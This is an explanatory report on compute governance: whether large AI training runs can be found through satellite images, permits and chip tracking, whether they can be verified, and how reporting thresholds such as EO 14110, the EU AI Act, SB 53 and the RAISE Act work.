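# Whether AI compute proved as detectable and verifiable as governance proposals assumed

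## What the 2021–2022 proposals assumed about compute

Compute governance is the idea that governments can oversee artificial intelligence by overseeing the hardware behind it. "Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs AI systems, and also the machines that supply it. The idea gained a following among AI policy researchers in 2021 and 2022. Its premise is that chips are physical objects, whereas algorithms and finished AI models are files that anyone who has them can copy. A chip sits in one place, draws power there, and came from one of a very small number of factories. If the most capable AI systems need tens of thousands of chips at once, a government that wants to know who is building those systems can look for the chips.

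How much weight that inference can bear depends first on how much hardware a large AI system takes.

### The size of a training run

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, the developer sets them by passing data through the model, measuring how wrong the output is, adjusting the numbers slightly and repeating the process, often for weeks or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and specialists count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, which are specialized data-center processors such as Nvidia's H100. Each server usually holds eight chips, and fast networking connects the servers. The data centers that house them are industrial buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. After training,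 developers run the model to answer users, which engineers call inference, on the same kinds of chips and often in the same kinds of buildings.

There are two ways to work out how big a run was, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out in 2022. Someone who knows the model's design and its training data can count the operations directly. Everyone else has to work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × training time

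A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size regulators later adopted as a threshold above which legal duties apply, would take roughly 32,500 NVIDIA H100 chips running for 90 days. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, but that figure relies on a shortcut for data full of zeros. Without the shortcut, the peak is about 989 trillion. Real runs are slower still because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI, gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large runs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on H100s. At 40%, one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Dividing 10^26 by that total gives the number of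 chips.

Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server brings this to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 1.82 times as much, so the whole run draws roughly 42 megawatts. Cooling and other building loads add perhaps a tenth. An average American home also draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so the run needs as much electricity as some 32,500 homes for three months, delivered to one site or a few.

The number of chips needed depends on utilization and training time. At 30% of peak, the developer needs about 43,000 chips instead. Longer training times make a secret run even harder to find. A developer willing to wait a full year could do the same 10^26 FLOP with about 8,000 H100s and 10 megawatts, though it would finish later than developers using more chips.

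An outsider can estimate only some of the terms in the formula. The building and its power supply limit how many chips it can hold, and the type of chip determines the peak speed. But the share of peak speed achieved and the length of the run are recorded in the owner's logs. Outside observation can therefore set an upper limit on what a site computed in a given period, but it gives little information about the actual amount. Even for a model as well known as GPT-4, Epoch AI had to infer the hardware and training time from secondhand reports. It places its compute estimate in a category with a 90% range of about 31-fold in either direction.

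### The argument in 2021

*Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a list of possible projects from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, contains an early version of the case for governing compute. Markus Anderljung, who wrote the part on compute, argued that powerful AI systems would probably need massive amounts of it, especially if the "scaling hypothesis" held, which is the view that models keep improving as developers train them on more compute. Compute also looked easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (talent, ideas and data) because it takes up physical space, consumes energy and comes from a very concentrated supply chain.

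The supply chain was as narrow as the proposals assumed, and it stayed narrow. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Cloud computing was also concentrated. Many AI developers rented their chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and Google made its own AI chips, called TPUs, available only for rent. A regulator could hope to deal with a few cloud providers and rely on them to oversee their customers.

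The assumption that a few companies hold most AI compute has held up. Epoch AI estimates that five large companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The 2021 list's proposals were tentative. Cloud companies might adopt know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which already required banks to establish who their customers were, and might cap how much compute any one customer could get. Anderljung also relayed an unpublished scheme by Shahar Avin, another researcher, under which actors would face more checks the more compute they could use. Actors with a great deal of compute would have to report what they were using it for, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator would make spot checks. Cloud and chip companies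 might form a consortium to disclose how much hardware they supplied to which countries. The United States and its allies might monitor where cutting-edge chips went around the world.

Anderljung was more cautious about using chips as leverage over China than much of the policy that followed. Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, wanted the US to preserve China's dependence on imported chips and use it as leverage. Anderljung thought most of the value lay in mutual dependence and in being able to see where the chips went, and guessed that American officials would find it very hard not to overuse the leverage. Overuse would push China to build its own chip industry, and other countries would then be unable to count its chips.

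The document that made the proposals also raised these doubts, which later summaries tend to omit. Anderljung wrote that good compute governance would probably not be enough if small amounts of compute could do great harm, if compute could be "very distributed" and untraceable, or if most of the harm came from governments with their own supply. Customers might also move to laxer providers. Amazon's cloud business dropped the social network Parler in early 2021, and Parler was back online with another host about a month later. Anderljung thought a richer and more technically skilled company would have managed it much faster. Monitoring would also raise privacy problems. The document left open how governments could tell whether cloud companies were obeying export controls, if those controls came to cover cloud computing.

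The document left questions open deliberately, since it was a set of prompts for other researchers. But this means the early case for compute governance rested on general physical facts about chips and buildings, with no worked-out method for checking anything.

### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable

Detailed designs came later. Proposals for checking where an exported chip is date from 2023 and 2024, and Shavit's monitoring design, the best-known plan for checking what chips have been doing, dates from 2023. The argument got its standard vocabulary in February 2024, when Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) named the properties that make compute governable in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that compute is detectable because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others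 from using it, and quantifiable because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. The concentrated supply chain reinforces all of these properties. A table in the paper rates compute "high" on every property and gives data, algorithms and talent no "high" ratings. The ratings are the judgment of nineteen authors, several of them then employed by OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about these ties healthy.

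Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as "quantifiable", meaning that people can easily measure, report and verify it. That is reasonable for hardware, since 32,500 H100s have a known combined speed. The amount of compute that went into a particular model is a different quantity, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and measuring it requires the owner's records or some substitute for them.

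The proposals also described limits to detectability. Most data centers should be easy to identify in satellite images, but an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial building. Nobody had yet shown that an AI supercomputer could be hidden this way, and doing so would probably raise its cost considerably. Most large data centers hold general-purpose machines, so finding one does not establish that it holds AI chips, let alone which models run on them.

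The largest sites have become easier to detect. Sastry and colleagues used as their example an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s drawing a little over 25 megawatts, while the largest data center that Epoch AI listed in 2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. But a training run of any fixed size has become harder to distinguish from other computing. The 10^26 FLOP example would now take up less than 5% of that one site for three months. Better algorithms add to the difficulty by cutting the compute that a given level of ability requires. Heim and colleagues conceded this but distinguished between two concerns: the developer of the most capable model at any time will still need an enormous site, while the hardware needed to reach a fixed level of dangerous ability keeps shrinking.

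The other worry from 2021, that compute would become distributed, has partly come true. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* that limits on power and cooling have spread AI clusters of more than 100,000 chips across several data centers. The buildings are still huge and belong to companies that announce them, so this is some way from the untraceable compute that Anderljung had in mind. But one training run can now span several buildings, so an inspector who counts the chips at a single address may miss most of the run.

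### Four claims, two kinds of checking

The claim that compute is governable includes at least four separate claims: that outsiders can find large computing sites, that governments can track chips from the factory to their end users, that cloud companies can establish who their customers are, and that someone can check what a set of chips has been computing. Each could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one rarely supports the others.

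The case for finding sites rests on their large buildings and electricity use, and the arithmetic above supports it well, at least for runs near the frontier. Chips are harder to follow. The concentrated supply chain makes it easy to know how many left the factory, but after the first sale they can pass through resellers and across borders. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a June 2023 interview with one of the main advocates of compute governance, describes AI chips as readily available and untracked. Heim wanted a registry of everyone holding more than 5,000 chips, and thought it feasible because fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. That was a rough guess in conversation, but the belief that regulators would have so few organizations to contact explains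 much of the period's optimism.

Billing is the obvious source of information about cloud customers. A provider charges by the chip-hour, so it has to know how many chips a customer used and for how long, but by design it knows little else. Heim pointed out that Netflix runs on Amazon's servers even though Amazon sells a competing video service, and that this works only because Amazon cannot see what Netflix is doing there. Chip counts and hours put an upper limit on the size of a run, but they don't identify the person behind a company that rents the chips, and if a customer splits an order among several providers, each sees only its own share.

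What the chips compute is the hardest of the four to determine. A chip processes a stream of very low-level instructions, and its owner has good commercial reasons to keep other details of the work private. Sastry and colleagues note some coarse signs, such as that a cluster serving users needs constant internet traffic, while one training a model usually reads its data from local storage. But legitimate work is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A large site that is busy around the clock could be serving users, running experiments or training a final model.

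These claims involve both detection and verification. Detection is finding a facility, chip or training run that nobody has declared. Verification is checking whether a declaration about known compute is true, or whether its owner is obeying a rule. The physical bulk of compute makes detection much easier. For example, a satellite image might reveal a new, unregistered building with a 42-megawatt power supply. Suppose the owner then registers the building, lists 32,500 H100s and states that they spent the last 90 days answering customers' questions. The site's bulk doesn't help verify that statement, because everything visible from the road is equally consistent with a 10^26 FLOP training run. Verification needs evidence from inside, such as logs, measurements of network traffic, or signed records from the chips themselves.

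How good that evidence has to be depends on whether the owner is cooperative or deceptive. A cooperative owner wants to be believed, but needs a way to let an inspector confirm its claim without handing over trade secrets or customers' data. Sastry and colleagues compare this to nuclear arms control, where inspectors can confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it is built. They also argue that honest parties should want such checks, because mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength during the Cold War "missile gap" scare produced political pressure for more American missiles. A deceptive owner wants a false statement to pass the check, and can feed a cluster fake internet traffic, show the inspector one building and train in another, or alter the software that writes the logs. A method's success with cooperative companies may therefore be very weak evidence that it would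 work against a smuggler or a hostile state.

Who physically holds the hardware also matters. A dishonest owner can open the case, while a dishonest cloud customer reaches the chips only through a network connection, and the provider can cut the customer off, wipe the machines and check that their built-in software is intact. Heim complained in the 2023 interview that policymakers who hear about controls built into chips tend to assume they will work. Heim said that securing the iPhone had taken years of effort, and that someone with $100 million to spend could probably still break into it.

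## Finding large data centers from outside

The claim that outsiders can find large computing sites has had more practical testing than any other claim behind compute governance, much of it in public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a free database of large AI data centers, built from satellite images, local permits and company disclosures. At launch it covered 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* page now lists 99, most of them American, with room for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The researchers buy their images from commercial vendors and read documents that anyone can request, so a government with its own satellites should do at least as well.

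### From a rumor to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that the search for a data center begins with a lead, usually from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases or social media. The New York Times pointed the researchers to Amazon sites in Mississippi. The researchers found other sites by accident, as when they noticed Amazon and Microsoft buildings while looking for a Meta data center in a business park. Cleanview, a firm that tracks American projects, notes in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that developers often operate through opaque holding companies for as long as possible, which limits how much company names help. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC.

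A lead may narrow the location only to a city or county. The researchers then search the area in Google Earth and in free, coarse images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, looking for cleared land and large new buildings. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found a big cleared tract with buildings on it and recognized the design from an Amazon data center they knew in Indiana. Warehouses and factories can look similar from above, so the researchers look for the combination of features that a modern AI data center has: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators (usually diesel), and an electrical substation nearby.

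Permits provide much of the information missing from the pictures. American operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. Operators often buy enough backup to carry the site's full load, in which case the permit gives a fair idea of that load before the building is finished, but the largest AI sites increasingly install far less. Applications may also contain blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Sometimes a company publishes the numbers itself. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave both the power capacity and the number of chips in its 2024 impact report.

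When nobody has published a number, the researchers count cooling equipment. Practically all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat, and the site has to get rid of it, so the cooling capacity limits how much power the chips can use. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It takes the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers, and gives an estimate of how much heat the unit can remove. From there:

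IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

"IT power" is what the servers and network equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The researchers counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

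The last step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

With Epoch AI's overheads included, each H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 69,000 of them. Outsiders usually don't know which chips a site holds, so Epoch AI infers the type from the owner and the opening date, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft site opened by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s. To compare sites with different hardware, it divides each site's total peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of one H100 and reports the result in H100-equivalents.

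Judging by equipment specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had reference values, its predictions were 77% to 118% of them. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it on the same data after seeing larger errors. In a broader analysis, they estimate that 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment is a bigger danger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, although they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

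Having several sources for the same site helps a good deal. The researchers had six estimates of total power for each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. An outsider can redo this arithmetic but would have more trouble repeating the image analysis that comes before it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method without much detail on how to read the images. A competing model from the research firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying clients.

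### Huawei's site at Horinger

These estimates rely heavily on American permits. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) had to depend much more on images. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution pictures of the three zones of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which contain nearly identical three-story buildings. The rooftops in the South and West zones carry many cooling towers, while those in the North zone carry only a few, and one building there has no visible cooling. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their floor space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded from the sparse cooling that the North zone probably holds ordinary computers. That left four buildings as candidates for housing AI servers, with room for 286 megawatts of IT power.

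The researchers then had to work out whether the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, colored "ghosts" around the fans suggest that they were spinning, because satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments and capture a moving blade in a different place in each color. Cars outside the building were further evidence. By August 18, 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. The fourth was complete by September, according to a local government announcement, and the researchers expect it to start up in December.

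The site's database entry, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, gives 170 megawatts in use, well short of 286 megawatts. The idle fourth building accounts for part of the gap. The rest comes from a report that about 76% of the server racks in the Horinger area are occupied, a figure Epoch AI applies to every building on the campus. This lowers the estimated capacity by about a quarter, and satellite images cannot confirm the percentage.

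Cottier and Bye converted megawatts to chips using estimates of Huawei's sales over time and assuming that chips went into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The upper end is almost four times the lower, so the estimate is far too imprecise for checking a declared chip count, though it is still quite informative for a policymaker who wants to know whether China has one enormous AI cluster or a middling one.

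An estimate of a site's compute depends as much on its chips as on its power. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest site in Epoch AI's database, uses about 0.84. An observer who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed it held the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.5. Cottier and Bye put Horinger's compute at 7% of Colossus 2's. The database now lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would lower the share to 5.5%.

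Horinger was never a secret, since land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony and Huawei's own documents describe the servers. The researchers therefore measured a site that had already been disclosed, and the owners of many of the American sites had announced them too. These measurements are a useful check on what owners say about size, but much weaker evidence that anyone would notice an undisclosed site.

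### How much of the world's compute has turned up

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who work at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, used Epoch AI's data in *How to Catch a GPU* to examine how well outsiders could find undeclared hardware under an international agreement. By their account, Epoch AI had located sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them.

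The 15% matches the figure in Epoch AI's announcement of November 2025, when the 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The 20.2 million is the larger total from a different dataset, on who owns AI chips. Taking 15% of 20.2 million gives about 3 million, half a million more than Epoch AI had reported finding. The 20.2 million is almost certainly a measure of computing power in H100-equivalents, in which one Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5, and not a count of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

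The 15% figure is out of date. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The share had tripled in thirteen months, even as the world's stock of chips grew. The early figure therefore mostly reflected how many sites the researchers had covered so far, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the effort had targeted only large ones. The database also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Epoch AI identifies sites below 100 megawatts as a remaining gap, and together these could hold a significant amount of compute.

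Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total chip sales, largely from chip companies' revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports. It does not trace individual chips, and its published figures are the middle estimates of a probability model. The data support the conclusion that a few large, named companies bought about 78% of the world's AI computing power, or 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese companies own 1.12 million (excluding smuggled chips) and everyone else owns 3.36 million. The dataset does not cover where any of the chips are, and it counts a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's.

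Koopmanschap and Barten then suppose that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving around a million with no known owner. They treat this as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is very high, since a million H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three days. The estimate also depends on the known owners having no undiscovered data centers.

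### Where the visible signs give out

Koopmanschap and Barten mainly asked how small a data center can get before outsiders can no longer detect it. They analyzed sites of four sizes, each a tenth as large as the one before, and assumed roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer could see | Prospects if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Good |
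| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers beside a fairly small building | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much poorer |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Practically none |

Smaller data centers are harder to identify from outside because they use the same cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with several towers looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, which supermarkets and mid-size offices also use. A site with 100 can use packaged units of the kind found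 on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records have the same problem. Data centers draw a high, flat load day and night, which distinguishes them from most commercial buildings but not from smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. The number of candidates also grows quickly as the search moves to smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts (a 70% range, and probably an undercount) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An agency could visit every site above 10 megawatts, but to find a 0.1-megawatt data center it would have to search through the larger group, plus millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges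 that use about as much electricity.

The best direct evidence for a 10-megawatt threshold comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built in 2025 to judge whether a satellite picture shows a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

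Four misses are too few to locate the program's real limit. The largest missed site was 3.2 megawatts and the sample had none between that and 10 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere in that gap. The result also covers only missed sites, but in a search of a whole country, the number of supermarkets the program mistook for data centers would matter just as much. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip line rests on this single open analysis. They write that it shows detection can work at that scale but does not establish the smallest site that someone could find with more effort or with an intelligence agency's equipment.

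Commercial experience suggests that detection can also fail above 10 megawatts, at least for a while. *The Weekly Vulcan Report*, a newsletter from the satellite monitoring company SynMax, reports that the company overlooked construction of a data center that covered much less ground than a typical 40-megawatt project. Crews cleared the land in January 2026, and the first structures appeared in June. SynMax found them only when it went back through its archive, even though the project was already on its list.

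All of these methods work less well when the owner deliberately conceals a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Even with a 10-megawatt blind spot, satellites can detect roughly the sites that matter for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though with little margin. A training run of that size would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed and would cut the time to about 145 days at the same share of peak. With 1,000 H100s and 16-bit numbers, the run would take eight years.

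Detection from outside cannot enforce a low compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in several proposed international agreements, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. An undetected cluster of 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so missing it hardly matters at that limit. The same cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, and 100 chips in a shipping container would reach it in 290. An agreement with that limit would have to depend on knowing where the chips went.

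As chips become more efficient, more compute will also fit in a data center too small for satellites to identify. Satellites detect cooling, which increases with power, but the amount of compute per megawatt depends on the chips. Ten megawatts of IT power would support about 5,000 H100-equivalents with Horinger's mix of Huawei chips, 7,000 with actual H100s and 12,000 with the hardware at Colossus 2.

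### Whether a large run still needs a large site

The case for monitoring large data centers assumes that a large training run happens in a single one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways this could change, which would pose very different problems for a government trying to find the hardware. Large companies could spread a run over several of their own data centers, or many small contributors could train a model together over the internet.

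Limits on power and cooling have already pushed large companies to spread out their data centers. AIgazine's *Decentralized AI Training*, a trade-site article, reports that Nvidia demonstrated training its Nemotron-4 340B model across data centers 1,000 kilometers apart with no meaningful loss of performance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, though it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. The average site in that sketch would still draw more than 800 megawatts and be easy to see in satellite images, but an observer would need another source to learn that the dozen sites were working on one model.

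Training over the internet could do away with large sites, but the obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and after every step the groups exchange their proposed corrections to the model, one number for each parameter. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at 32 bits per number, the corrections take up 288 gigabytes. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, each exchange would take nearly 11 hours, and a training run involves many thousands of steps.

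The largest run of this kind reported by March 2026 got around the problem by communicating rarely and sending very little. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that scattered participants trained over ordinary internet links, earning rewards for the computing power they contributed. Each participant needed a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and kept a full copy of the model. The copies trained separately for 30 steps between exchanges. The software then split the corrections into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each number's rounded value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant added what it left out to a running total, so a small correction that kept recurring could still be sent later.

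Anyone with the hardware could join the training run, and participants came and went. A validator program tested whether each contribution improved the model and chose which ones to use. The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The new model did somewhat worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several tests of everyday reasoning.

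Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × words or word fragments of training text). That is about 200 times less than 10^26 and about 1,000 times less than the compute used for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, and frontier runs have grown since. But Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs grew about 5-fold. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years.

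Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, more because of the supply of chips than because of bandwidth. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and the largest shared computing effort so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, with some $30 billion of equipment, is a more generous comparison. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI site, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Spreading out the chips also makes training less efficient. In one set of experiments, going from one group of chips to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a third, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute for the same result. Internet training could still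 produce models above a fixed legal threshold, without a large building for a regulator to find.

The compute that a given level of ability requires keeps falling. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as one of the main pressures on detection but don't estimate the rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They compared more than 200 language model evaluations and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, though the range allows for anything from less than a year and a half to almost four years. The 10,000 H100s would then need 29 days, and 1,000 of them, in a building that looks like any other, could do it in 290. The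 study measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities may not fall at the same rate.

### What an outside view leaves unknown

Even when a data center is in plain view, outsiders can learn little about the work it does. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from those that do other computing. Epoch AI's analysis of the Horinger rooftops shows that satellite images can help, because AI servers need much more cooling than other servers. Scher and Thiergart also suggest infrared images, because a busy data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. But infrared images, like the sight of spinning fans, only show that the machines are on.

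The user may also be unknown, since rental arrangements for particular data centers are often secret, as Epoch AI notes. Epoch AI has to estimate how much compute OpenAI or Anthropic uses from the companies' own disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates. Monitoring a site's internet traffic would not reliably reveal a training run, because the run's distinctive traffic passes between chips inside the building and very little of it needs to leave, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

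*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence, such as measurements taken inside data centers and whistleblower reports.

A large training run can also start and finish between observations. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could sustain about 3 × 10^20 operations per second in training, enough to complete 10^26 FLOP in four days. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would need about five weeks. Epoch AI's timeline for the campus has entries for June 7 and August 18, 2026, and none in the ten weeks between. A 10^26 FLOP run could have fit between those dates, or the chips could have spent the whole summer answering customers' questions, and the fans would have been running in either case.

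## Reporting training runs to governments

Satellite images can show how much a data center could have computed, but only the owner knows how much it did compute. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have tried to close this gap by law. Their main instrument is the compute threshold, a number of operations above which a model's developer takes on legal duties. The developer calculates the size of a planned training run and, if it exceeds the threshold, must notify a regulator, publish safety documents, or both.

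Regulators chose training compute largely because it can be estimated before a model exists, while the model's abilities can't be tested until afterward. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead, so it knows roughly how large the run will be.

| Rule | Threshold | What the government receives | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) and the BIS proposal to carry it out | 10^26 operations; also clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second | Training plans, safety test results, size of clusters | Commerce Department | $10,000 and a year in prison | Order revoked, proposal never adopted |
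| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The compute estimate and the method behind it | European Commission | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Risk summaries and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Disclosures and incident reports | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts January 1, 2027 |

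### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA (DatacenterDynamics, *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*). Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the cutoff for clusters as 10^20 operations per second, with networking of at least 100 gigabits per second.

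Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak speed, so a cluster of 32,500 would have been exempt, even though it could complete a 10^26-operation run in 90 days. The developer would still have had to report the model. When a developer rented a larger cluster, the order would have given the government separate reports from the developer and the hardware's owner, which officials could have compared. The European and state laws lack this advantage.

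In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary, says companies would notify BIS each quarter of their plans for the next six months, and BIS would then send follow-up questions. The proposal kept the speed cutoff for clusters but raised the networking cutoff to 300 gigabits per second. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives its legal basis as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to defense. Willfully refusing to answer such a survey is a crime, hence the prison term in the table. The order also prompted a separate proposal that cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

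BIS had run a pilot survey but had not adopted the reporting rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Ansari argues that the order still showed that compute reporting was practical to administer. That seems too strong, given that regular reports never began.

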